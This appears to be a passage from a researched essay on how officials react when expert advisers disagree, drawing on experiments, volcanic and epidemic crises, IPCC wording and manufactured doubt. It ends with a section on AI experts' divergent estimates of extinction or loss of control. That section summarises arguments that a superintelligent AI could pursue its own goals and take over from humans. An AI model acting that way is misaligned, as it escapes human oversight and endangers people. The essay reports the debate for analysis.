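Conflict clearly damaged the firms' reputation only when the estimates were about house fires. Insurers have plenty of records of fires and expect modellers to agree about them. When the fire estimates conflicted, 72% of insurers found something unusual about them, compared with 15% when the firms agreed on 1%. For hurricanes, precise agreement seemed stranger to insurers than conflict. About half found it unusual when both firms gave exactly 1%, probably because they knew that different climate models give different answers.

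Insurers also took disagreement as a sign that a question was hard. All 29 who read conflicting estimates thought that the risk of flood damage was very difficult to estimate, compared with only 8% of those whose firms agreed on 1%. An official who has never dealt with a volcano may expect volcanologists to agree as readily as fire modellers do, so advisers might lose less credibility if they explained early why eruptions are hard to forecast.

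Insurers tend to be cautious when experts give them conflicting estimates, but officials may not react in the same way. An insurer can charge a little more, and may lose some customers if it overcharges. A prefect deciding whether to evacuate a town has no such intermediate option, and an unnecessary evacuation disrupts thousands of lives and makes the prefect an obvious target for blame.

### How officials use evidence

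The closest experiment with real policymakers took place at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* found that policymakers there generally preferred known probabilities to unknown ones. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports a related experiment with 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The policymakers estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100, read what climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions, and then answered again for that path.

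The researchers randomly varied how much of the models' disagreement the policymakers saw. Some saw only the average and the range that contained 90% of the predictions. Others also saw the predictions outside that range, and a third group saw every model's prediction as a separate dot.

Policymakers who saw every prediction moved closer to the models' forecasts, except on the chance of more than 4°C of warming. Policymakers rated all three versions equally credible, averaging 4.6 out of 7. Showing the disagreement therefore made the forecasts more persuasive without making them less credible. But the estimates differed only by degree and appeared in a single chart, and no scientist told the policymakers that another was wrong.

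In every version, the policymakers stuck closely to their earlier opinions. Only 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 18% did not change their opinions at all. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position.

Other officials are also very sure of their opinions. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed about 400 policymakers, aid workers and researchers, mostly at the workshops or headquarters of two development banks. The policymakers were more optimistic than the researchers about how well aid programmes would work, and more certain, although they knew less about those programmes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports similar overconfidence among national security officials,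 which two minutes of training significantly reduced.

Vivalt and Coville also tested whether people pay enough attention to how precise a study is. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a new study finds 4. The official should move to

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* is the variance of the official's own estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a larger variance means more uncertainty.) If the official's standard deviation is 1 point and the study's is 0.5, *k* is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the new estimate is 3.6. If the study's is 2 points, *k* is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the new estimate is only 2.4.

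In the experiment, people did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies, and they changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. These errors could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than they should, and made their ranges 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers in how they used new results. The errors suggest a drawback of the vague but united advice that people prefer. An official who hears "10% to 30%" from every adviser may remember 20% and forget the range. The uncertainty is hard to miss when one adviser says 10% and another says 30%.

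When experts present a consistent message, officials often act on it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. They valued larger studies more and on average moved their opinions towards the results, though about a quarter did not change their minds. In the second, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay tax. Attending raised the chance that a town was using such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%, when measured 15 to 24 months later.

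American officials have shown similar openness. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Daniel Bergan and colleagues, describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, such as a single small study or a news story, barely changed it. Political Science Now's *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?* describes Lee's experiment with state and local policymakers on needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Those who read a summary of expert opinion moved towards it, even when it went against their party's usual view.

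The officials in Brazil and the United States could therefore tell good evidence from bad to some extent, and might do the same with two conflicting advisers. But the officials did not hear from an expert who argued the opposite, and tax letters are much less contentious than a lockdown.

### Choosing the expert who suits

Expert disagreement may influence what officials decide. A rival explanation is that officials decide first, because of money, ideology or fear of blame, and then choose the expert who agrees with them. In that case, a public split only gives them a respectable excuse for a decision they would have made anyway.

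Political controversy can explain most of the evidence that seems to show officials losing trust in scientists who disagree. Governments ignore advice most often on the most politically contested questions, where journalists also look for dissenters and parties and campaign groups give them a platform. Splits and ignored advice would therefore occur together even if disagreement never lowered officials' trust in scientists. Officials can also create a split themselves by appointing a panel of known contrarians, as the US Energy Secretary did in 2025. Boris Johnson already disliked the idea of a lockdown when he heard scientists on both sides in September 2020.

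There is some direct evidence that politicians favour the experts whose conclusions suit them. In *What happens when policy analysts disagree?*, a former employee of Ohio's legislature recalls that the state had two official forecasts of tax revenue, and that legislative leaders usually chose the less accurate one because it was less cautious. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that leaders preferred the more convenient figures even when they could have compared the forecasters' records. *Your Facts vs. Mine* (Dinerstein, 2025) summarises a study in *Science* that found that Democrats and Republicans cite different research.

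Politicians may also defend their opinions harder when they have to explain them. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to judge information about public and private providers of schools and care for older people, services that these politicians oversaw. When participants had to write down a justification, members of the public relied less on their existing attitudes, but politicians relied on them more. If national leaders behave the same way, making ministers explain why they rejected their advisers' advice may improve their arguments but not their decisions.

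Officials may adjust their advice to suit a politician's preferences without being asked. Dissanayake (2022), in *Essays in Decision-Making and Organizational Behaviour in Public Bureaucracies*, asked civil servants in a large UK government department to recommend how to spend £35 million. Some learned that a politician preferred the less effective option. This made junior officials, but not senior ones, more likely to recommend against the evidence.

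The political-cover explanation has two main weaknesses. First, Lee's policymakers accepted expert views that conflicted with their party's, and the World Health Organization revised its position on airborne spread after an appeal by dissenters whose conclusion was inconvenient for it. Second, leaders may choose weak advisers for reasons other than cover. In the formal model in *Advice and Competence* (2025), leaders sometimes prefer less competent advisers because they must trade off how often they get advice against how informative it is.

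Cover from blame can also change a decision, even when the official's estimate of the danger and trust in the scientists stay the same. In a variation on the cost-loss rule, suppose an evacuation costs 5 million, an eruption would cause a loss of 100 million, and the official believes there is a 4% chance of one. The expected loss from waiting is 4 million, so the official should wait. But an official who ignores unanimous scientists and turns out to be wrong will also face blame, which may feel as bad as losing another 50 million. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.04 × 150 million, or 6 million, so the official evacuates. If one scientist has publicly said that the volcano is safe, the blame may shrink to the equivalent of 10 million. The expected loss falls to 4.4 million, and the official waits.

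Unanimous advice can give leaders political cover too, because they can present a political choice as following the science. *Policymaking During Crises* argues that leaders are tempted both to dismiss unwelcome experts as politically motivated and to hide disagreement among the rest. It also argues that open disagreement makes it harder for leaders to pass off political judgements as expert advice.

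### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking officials what they would prefer to do, randomly showing them either united or divided advisers, and then letting them decide.

| Situation | If the split damages credibility | If the split provides cover |
|---|---|---|
| The official already agreed with the majority's advice | Trusts the advisers less and may not follow them | Follows the advice as before |
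| The official disliked the majority's advice | Trusts both sides less | Rejects the advice more often and praises the dissenter |
| The public will never learn of the split | Reacts as if it were public | Hardly reacts |
| The dissenter turns out to have a poor forecasting record | Goes back to the majority's advice | Keeps citing the dissenter |

Varying whether the disagreement is secret is the most useful of these tests, because officials can doubt their advisers in private but can only use a dissenter as an excuse if other people have heard of the dissent. Such an experiment is feasible, since *Out of the Loop Again* tested 117 British MPs through the polling company YouGov in October 2024.

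In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2026) plan to use a similar approach to separate doubts about evidence from dislike of its conclusions. They will survey 100 to 300 American officials who run savings programmes. In their earlier study, officials who learned that a popular policy had not worked became less keen on running further experiments. In the new survey, some officials will see only a disappointing result, and others will also see why the study is reliable. If the officials' reluctance comes from doubts about the study, the extra information should reduce it. If the reluctance persists, they probably just dislike the result. Researchers could adapt this design to conflicting advisers by giving some officials each adviser's record of past forecasts.

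No survey can reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, so historians also need records of what officials wanted before their advisers disagreed. Diaries and messages from that time are better evidence than statements to an inquiry years later, when officials have a reason to say they listened to everyone. If a leader's position changed soon after a disagreement became public, without new information about the danger, the disagreement probably contributed. Historians would still need evidence of whether the leader had stopped believing the scientists or had only found it safer to ignore them.

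## Should advisers speak with one voice or show their disagreement?

Advisers can decide beforehand how to handle their disagreements, though they cannot control how officials react to a split. Volcanologists have a written policy of speaking with one voice. Some researchers in climate science and science policy want advisers to disagree openly instead. A third approach is a joint statement that grades each claim and records where the advisers disagree.

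### One voice

In 1999 a subcommittee of the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior published *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*. The subcommittee wanted crisis teams to speak in public "with a single scientific voice", above all about forecasts, warnings and scientific disagreements. Its members included Franco Barberi, who sat on the commission at L'Aquila ten years later.

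Their main concern was that officials who hear scientists contradict one another may delay decisions that would protect people, or follow whichever scientist has more appeal in the media. Fearnley, Winson and colleagues (*Volcano Crisis Communication*, 2017) blame the about 2,000 deaths from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico on mixed messages from scientists to the military's emergency managers, along with poor monitoring and a lack of background information.

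The subcommittee also wrote that public bickering "causes officials and the public to distrust all scientists". It offered no evidence, and the claim is too strong. Most of Guadeloupe's evacuees still trusted scientists in 1978, and contradiction had only small effects in most experiments.

The policy allows some disagreement. Team members first estimate the probability of each outcome separately, as Montserrat's scientists did, and then all agree to support the combined result. If serious differences remain, a neutral spokesperson should explain them in public. The subcommittee wanted scientists to acknowledge uncertainty, but warned that people in some countries mistake this for incompetence. In other countries, it said, people see perfect agreement as a sign of a cover-up. It also wanted scientists to give probabilities instead of using words such as "soon" and "high risk".

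The subcommittee wanted one spokesperson but did not require scientists to agree. It said that visiting scientists who cannot accept the local team's view should ask the team to announce the disagreement and let the visitors explain it at the same time. If the team refused, the visitors would have to weigh the benefits of speaking out against the damage to scientists' credibility, with public safety coming first.

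### Popocatépetl, 1996

Popocatépetl, a volcano about 70 kilometres from Mexico City, began erupting in December 1994 after nearly six decades of quiet. The authorities evacuated more than 50,000 people, many of whom were angry when nothing worse happened. By spring 1996 a lava dome was growing in the crater, and a small explosion had killed five climbers. In May the American volcanologist Stanley Williams spent a week measuring the volcano's gases from a distance. According to the Los Angeles Times, Roberto Meli, who directed Mexico's disaster prevention centre, called him "irresponsible" for saying that the volcano might soon become dangerously explosive.

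The two men disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Will El Popo Pop or Is It Just Blowing Smoke?*, Meli said that a large explosion was possible but that "the probability is not very high". Williams said he was not predicting a disaster like the one at Saint-Pierre in 1902, but wanted people to know that ash could build up dangerously on their roofs. Williams did not say the most alarming line, that the volcano was "threatening one of the most populous regions on earth", which came from a *New York Times* article about him.

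After that article, Meli refused to work with Williams. He complained that Williams had given the press shocking news without knowing enough about the volcano. Williams said he lacked the information to interpret his readings partly because the Mexicans would not share theirs. A month later, Williams acknowledged that the volcano had become quieter. Under the later guidelines, both men were at fault, Williams for talking to the press as a visitor and Meli for withholding data and refusing help.

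Mexican scientists had themselves asked Williams for help three years earlier. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports that Claus Siebe and Hugo Delgado told an undersecretary in 1993 about signs that the volcano was becoming active, and that she asked for proof. Siebe contacted Williams, who was recovering from injuries suffered in an eruption in Colombia and so sent a student with an instrument for measuring gas. The volcano erupted the following year, and Siebe later helped write the 1999 guidelines.

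Mexico later developed a more formal way of speaking with one voice. *Scientific and public responses to the ongoing volcanic crisis at Popocatépetl Volcano* (De la Cruz-Reyna and Tilling, 2008) describes a traffic-light system with three colours for the public and seven levels of preparedness for officials. An official scientific committee chooses the most likely scenarios, which determine the alert.

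A less likely scenario could kill more people than the most likely one. De la Cruz-Reyna and Tilling used past eruptions to estimate the chance of at least one eruption of each size in any 20-year period. For eruptions of a given size with an average yearly rate *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. They measured size on the volcanic explosivity index, on which each step from 2 upwards means roughly ten times more erupted material.

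| Explosivity | Eruptions on record | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 in 500 years | 41% |
| 3 | 3 in 500 years | 11% |
| 4 | 2 in 1,000 years | 3.9% |
| 5 | 10 in 15,000 years | 1.3% |
| 6 | 10 in 40,000 years | 0.5% |

An eruption of size 5 or above could drop ash on more than 20 million people. The two bottom rows together put the chance of such an eruption at nearly 2%. These figures average over quiet and restless periods, so the chance is presumably higher when the volcano is active. An official who hears only about the most likely scenario would not learn of this risk.

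The system did not guarantee that people would obey, either. During a more violent phase in December 2000, most of the 30,000 villagers on the volcano's flanks refused an order to leave, according to The Independent's *Mexicans in path of volcano refuse to abandon homes*.

### Santorini, 2025

Thousands of earthquakes shook the seabed near Santorini, a volcanic Greek island, from late January 2025, and more than 13,000 people left voluntarily. The Ministry of Climate Crisis and Civil Protection's *Ενημέρωση στο Υπουργείο Κλιματικής Κρίσης και Πολιτικής Προστασίας* (2025) is a transcript of the briefing that scientists gave the prime minister on 5 February. Efthymios Lekkas, who heads the state's earthquake planning organisation, said that for the first time in his 16 years in the post, scientists were not creating rivalries, and that the whole scientific community was speaking through two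 official committees.

The experts at the briefing treated the mild unrest under Santorini's own volcano as separate from the earthquakes, which the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, blamed on a fault. He and his civil protection minister both said nobody could predict what would happen next, so the official message was much more careful than the one at L'Aquila.

But scientists were already disagreeing in public. Two days earlier Akis Tselentis, a seismologist on one of the committees, had written on Facebook that the earthquakes were probably leading up to a larger one, the Greek newspaper To Vima (2025) reported. He also suggested rising magma could be activating the faults. On 7 February Lekkas told citizens to pay attention only to official scientific announcements. In Orthodoxia News Agency's *Ο Ευθύμης Λέκκας για το σενάριο των 6 Ρίχτερ* (2025), he said the area could produce an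 earthquake of at most about magnitude 6, and that one that large was very unlikely.

Tselentis resigned on 11 February. He accused the government of adding members to the committee's meetings for political reasons, and ministry sources replied that "personal agendas should not concern anyone", according to To Vima. On the same day Costas Synolakis of the Academy of Athens said it was too early to rule out an eruption. He described three scenarios: a swarm that led to nothing, a larger earthquake, or a minor eruption.

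On 16 February the committees unanimously attributed the earthquakes to "a combination of tectonic and deeper magmatism", according to Proto Thema's *Santorini* (2025). Five days after Tselentis left, the official explanation included the magma he had been talking about. In *Volcanic crisis reveals coupled magma system at Santorini and Kolumbo*, Isken, Karstens and colleagues (2025) later calculated that about 0.31 cubic kilometres of magma had pushed into a crack about 13 kilometres long, stopping 3 to 5 kilometres below the seabed. Their co-author Paraskevi Nomikou had spoken at the 5 February briefing.

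The dissenters were wrong about other things. Tselentis rejected claims that the earthquakes were weakening, and blamed politicians and hotel owners for spreading those claims. A year later, the director of the Athens Geodynamic Institute said the decline had begun on 12 and 13 February, almost immediately after the resignation. Synolakis had said that one night's earthquakes were volcanic and showed magma rising, but later analysis did not confirm reports of volcanic tremor, and the institute found that there had been no immediate risk of an eruption. Tselentis and Lekkas had both said that a magnitude 6 earthquake was possible, and the largest was 5.3. Neither gave a probability, so the outcome does not show which of them judged the risk better.

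Papadopoulos (2026), in *Large volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, and tsunamis in Santorini*, argues that "uncontrolled public statements" by specialists and others, along with the authorities' unprecedented precautions, increased people's anxiety. Telling people to listen only to the committees could not remove the disagreement, because a committee member was among those disagreeing. A spokesperson could have said on 5 February that most members thought the faults were moving on their own, while some thought magma was pushing them. That would have followed the volcanologists' guidelines more closely than Lekkas's claim of harmony did.

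### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argued for showing disagreement in *Keep it complex* (2010), a *Nature* article. He wrote that officials press experts for a single, definitive answer even when the evidence cannot support one, and that experts should resist. He started from the premise that "risk" covers only one of the situations advisers face.

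| | Advisers can estimate probabilities | Advisers cannot estimate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree on what the outcomes are** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **They do not agree on what the outcomes are** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

Outside the first box, Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable interpretations along with the assumptions and values behind each. The public quarrel in Guadeloupe was plural but hardly conditional, because Tazieff and Brousse offered opposite conclusions and neither told the public what evidence would have changed his mind.

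In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues raised a related objection about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They accepted that consensus had helped establish that humans were warming the planet, but thought governments now also needed to hear about "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay".

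Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists could not model it well. The report mentioned the omission, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. The scientists had agreed on the part of the rise they could calculate, which was less dangerous than the part they could not.

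The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how a consensus can go wrong in an emergency. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed it had infected other soldiers. In March federal health advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the next administration's health secretary commissioned.

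They found that the advisers were much less sure than their recommendation implied. Nobody had asked them to write down a probability, and in later interviews most put the chance of a pandemic well below 50%. The advice became more certain as it moved up through the government. The health secretary wrote to the White House budget office that "the projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford then gathered leading scientists and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He offered to speak privately with anybody who had doubts, but nobody came.

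One adviser, Russell Alexander, had favoured making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The government instead started injecting people in October, although nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

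The advisers had good reason to recommend a vaccine, since even a 10% chance of a repeat of 1918 would have justified making one. Neustadt and Fineberg thought their mistake was to combine the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, and to leave no point at which officials would look at the evidence again. Storing the vaccine was risky because flu might have spread faster than nurses could inject people. But if Ford had received Alexander's option along with the odds, he could have weighed the weeks lost by waiting against the risk of injuring healthy people.

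Plural advice would have helped Ford because he had months, but a prefect who must decide on an evacuation by nightfall has less use for four interpretations. In *Resilient science*, Donovan and the volcanologist Clive Oppenheimer argue that crisis response suffers when experts assemble hurriedly and the information is in dispute. They want advisory arrangements that are flexible and clear from the outset, and they criticise scientists who responded to the L'Aquila verdict by trying to assert their authority.

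### A joint statement that grades its claims

The IPCC publishes a single text but grades the claims in it. It uses one scale for how likely something is, with each term standing for a range of probability, and another for confidence in the finding.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
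| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree about it. It is separate from likelihood, which has its own scale. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. An ice-sheet expert may think a collapse this century unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the models are poor. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean that the event is improbable may ignore a serious danger.

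In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report that used the likelihood terms and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. Many put "very likely" well below 90%, even when they had the IPCC's definitions. A larger 2014 study in 24 countries also found that people's answers were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so strong findings sounded weaker and remote possibilities sounded more likely. People came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

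Even readers who know the IPCC's likelihood scale can forget that the true figure may fall outside a stated range. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. "Likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The IPCC had low confidence in a projection approaching 2 metres but could not rule it out, because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. Giving both the likely range and the less certain higher figure largely answers the objection from 2007, and the format has since spread to other fields, including joint reports on AI.

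The IPCC records dissent only in part. Its label "low agreement" shows that experts differ, but not how many hold each view or why. Governments also approve the summary line by line. The Bank of England, by contrast, publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, so outsiders can later check each member's judgement.

### Peru, 1981

Expert panels can also examine one scientist's alarming claim in public. Brian Brady, a physicist at the US Bureau of Mines, predicted that an earthquake above magnitude 9 would strike off Peru's coast near Lima in 1981. Richard Olson, Bruno Podesta and Joanne Nigg describe the case in *The Politics of Earthquake Prediction* (1989). Peruvians had reason to take Brady seriously because he worked for the American government and William Spence, a government geophysicist, supported him.

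In January 1981 the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a group of scientists who advised the US Geological Survey, questioned Brady at length. The council found nothing in his data or theory to support the dates, places and sizes of the earthquakes he predicted, and advised that Peru's government should not take the prediction seriously. Its members said they would have no serious reservations about being in Lima on those dates. The first date passed without the predicted earthquake at the end of June, and Brady withdrew the prediction in July.

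The council rejected a prediction, which is easier to justify than declaring a city safe, as an official did at L'Aquila. Great earthquakes had struck the coast of central Peru in 1940, 1966 and 1974. Three in 41 years implies a chance of about 7% a year, or roughly 1 in 5,000 on any one day. The members could reasonably accept that risk for a short visit, but people who lived in Lima still needed strong houses.

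A panel's verdict does not end public fear. People in Lima remained anxious until the dates had passed. In 1990, Iben Browning, a business consultant, predicted an earthquake in Missouri for early December. Many schools closed even though a panel of seismologists had rejected his method, and no earthquake came. The volcanologists' guidelines cite that episode when they recommend a panel for extreme cases.

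### When a lone warning is right

Brady and Browning were wrong, but other people who contradicted official advice have been right. Siebe and Delgado were right in 1993 that Popocatépetl was becoming active again, and so were the scientists who protested that the World Health Organization was wrong about airborne spread of COVID-19. A rule that only the official team may speak would have further delayed the organization's correction.

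Under the cost-loss rule, officials can act on such warnings without believing them all. Suppose one in 50 lone warnings from qualified scientists proves correct, and the disaster would cost 100 million. Any precaution that would prevent the loss is worth taking if it costs less than 2 million. That rules out evacuating a city, but it can justify extra instruments, a quick review by outsiders and a public plan for what to do if the signs worsen. The Mexican undersecretary's request for proof was sensible by this rule, since it led to gas measurements that cost little.

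When a lone adviser gives a warning in absolute terms, officials have to accept or reject the whole claim. They can use the warning more easily if it comes with a probability and a list of signs that would confirm it. If the committee also publishes it beside the majority's estimate, people can later see who was right.

### When hedging sounds like reassurance

Some advisers fear that officials will take any doubt as permission to wait. Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, began to erupt steam and ash in September 1985. In October scientists published a map showing that mudflows could reach Armero, a town of almost 30,000 people in a valley below. On the afternoon of 13 November, ash fell on the town, and people heard on the radio that they should stay calm. The main eruption came at about nine that evening and melted part of the ice cap. Mud reached Armero about two and a half hours later.

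More than 23,000 people died in the Armero disaster. Fearnley and colleagues write that scientists issued an alert in time but local authorities and communities failed to act. They add that residents probably underestimated the danger because they did not understand the terms used in the education campaigns. The volcanologist Barry Voight (1990) blamed officials who were unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

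Advisers can honestly be uncertain about whether an event will happen and firm about what to do if it does. The scientists could not say when the volcano would erupt, and officials treated this as a reason to wait. But the scientists were much surer of where the mud would go. They could have said, "We do not know whether it will erupt this month. If it does, mud will bury Armero within hours, so walk uphill as soon as you hear the alarm." The second sentence is almost categorical, and the evidence supported it.

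Colombia did much better at another volcano, Huila, in 2006 and 2007. Fearnley and colleagues credit clear communication and a working alert system with saving hundreds of lives from mudflows there. Hedging cannot have been the whole problem at Ruiz, because eruption forecasts were still uncertain twenty years later.

Officials can also overstate a risk by removing a hedge, as they did when they turned a possible flu pandemic into a million expected deaths. A numerical probability is harder to distort than the word "possible", particularly if the advisers publish it themselves.

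### Manufactured dissent

When advisers disagree openly, people who profit from doubt can exploit it. After studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies hired a public relations firm in December 1953. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, stressing that scientists disagreed and promising to pay for research. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how some of the same scientists and methods reappeared in the dispute over climate change. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised politicians to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a central issue.

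These campaigns used true statements, since scientists were uncertain about some things. If advisers honestly report a 90% chance that humans cause most of the warming, campaigners can focus on the other 10%. But if advisers hid their doubts to avoid this, campaigners would have a scandal to use once the doubts came out, as critics of lockdowns did with the "fringe epidemiologists" email.

The US Surgeon General took a better approach when he set up a committee on smoking in 1962. He let outside organisations, including the tobacco industry's, strike names from the list of candidates, and chose nobody who had already taken a public position. About half of the ten members smoked. When the committee concluded in 1964 that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, tobacco companies could not easily call it biased. The rival American climate panels of 2025 were easier to accuse of bias because their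 members had well-known views.

A committee can also make dissent harder to fake. It can publish how many members hold each view, so that one contrarian does not look like half the profession. It can require dissenters to disclose who pays them and to give a probability that others can later check against the outcome. A company that only wants to spread doubt has little reason to commit to one.

Officials should not dismiss dissenters for their motives alone, because accusations about motive are easy to make in bad faith. The Greek ministry hinted that Tselentis had a personal agenda and did not respond to what he said about the magma. He in turn accused hotel owners of promoting the idea that the earthquakes were fading, a claim that turned out to be correct. People with an interest in a claim can still be right, so a committee has to examine the evidence.

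## How divided are AI experts over catastrophic risk, and what have governments made of it?

AI experts have contradicted one another in front of politicians for several years, some of them without qualification. Their estimates of catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Few of these experts hold an advisory post, and officials mostly hear from them at hearings, in newspapers and through open letters.

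### What the surveys found

AI Impacts ran the most often cited survey of AI researchers in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. It asked in four wordings how likely extinction or something similar was. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The table shows one of those questions alongside more recent surveys.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
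|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The audience at a Harvard event, about two years later | Nearly the same | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |
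| A panel of expert forecasters, May and June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event by 2050 | Median 62% |

The researchers' mean answer in 2023 was three times their median because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean much more than a median. An official who trusted every respondent equally should use the mean, but one who suspected that the extreme answers were careless might prefer the median.

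The choice of respondents matters more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the source of the Harvard figures, notes that the audience chose to come. People who choose to attend an event about extinction, or who work to prevent it, are probably more worried than the average researcher.

The last two rows of the table concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives a median of 70% for a group of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. These high figures do not contradict the 5%, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as one of these smaller disasters even if nobody died and people remained in control.

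Low figures can mislead in the same way. The Intelligibberish blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its headline from a University College London survey that asked open-ended questions. A researcher who mentioned misinformation in response might still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

### How certain the experts sound

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects probabilities that prominent people have given in public, mostly from other people's lists.

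| Expert | Stated probability of "doom" |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% |
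| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Below 0.01% |

These people were not all answering the same question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some use "doom" for extinction alone, while others include lesser disasters. Christiano's answers also vary with the question. In 2023 he put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI's arrival at 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future in that time at 46%, which is the only one of the two figures on the list.

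Hinton's figure depends on how much he defers to his colleagues. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, not 10–20%. Hinton has said that his own view is above 50% but he gives a lower number because other experts disagree. An official who averaged Hinton's 10–20% with LeCun's estimate would count the sceptics twice.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave the best-known warning of near-certain extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so developers cannot choose the systems' goals. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would pursue its own goals and use up what humans need to survive. Their near-certainty applies only if someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods. They want an international ban,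 which would make no sense if they thought extinction inevitable. If there were a 60% chance that someone would build it and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, the overall chance of extinction would be 57%, though a person who reads only the cover will probably remember 100%.

LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world, and that engineers will build guardrails into the systems that replace them. His claim about planning has held up poorly, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. He puts the risk at no more than 0.01%, which is a little less dismissive than his language, because a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people equals 800,000 expected deaths.

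Other warnings are more qualified than their headlines. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, told the New York City Council that loss of control was more likely than not "on the current path", and that it "could" end in extinction. The headline of Gioino (2026), *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, leaves out "on the current path". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, told the same hearing that the chance of an AI takeover was about one in three.

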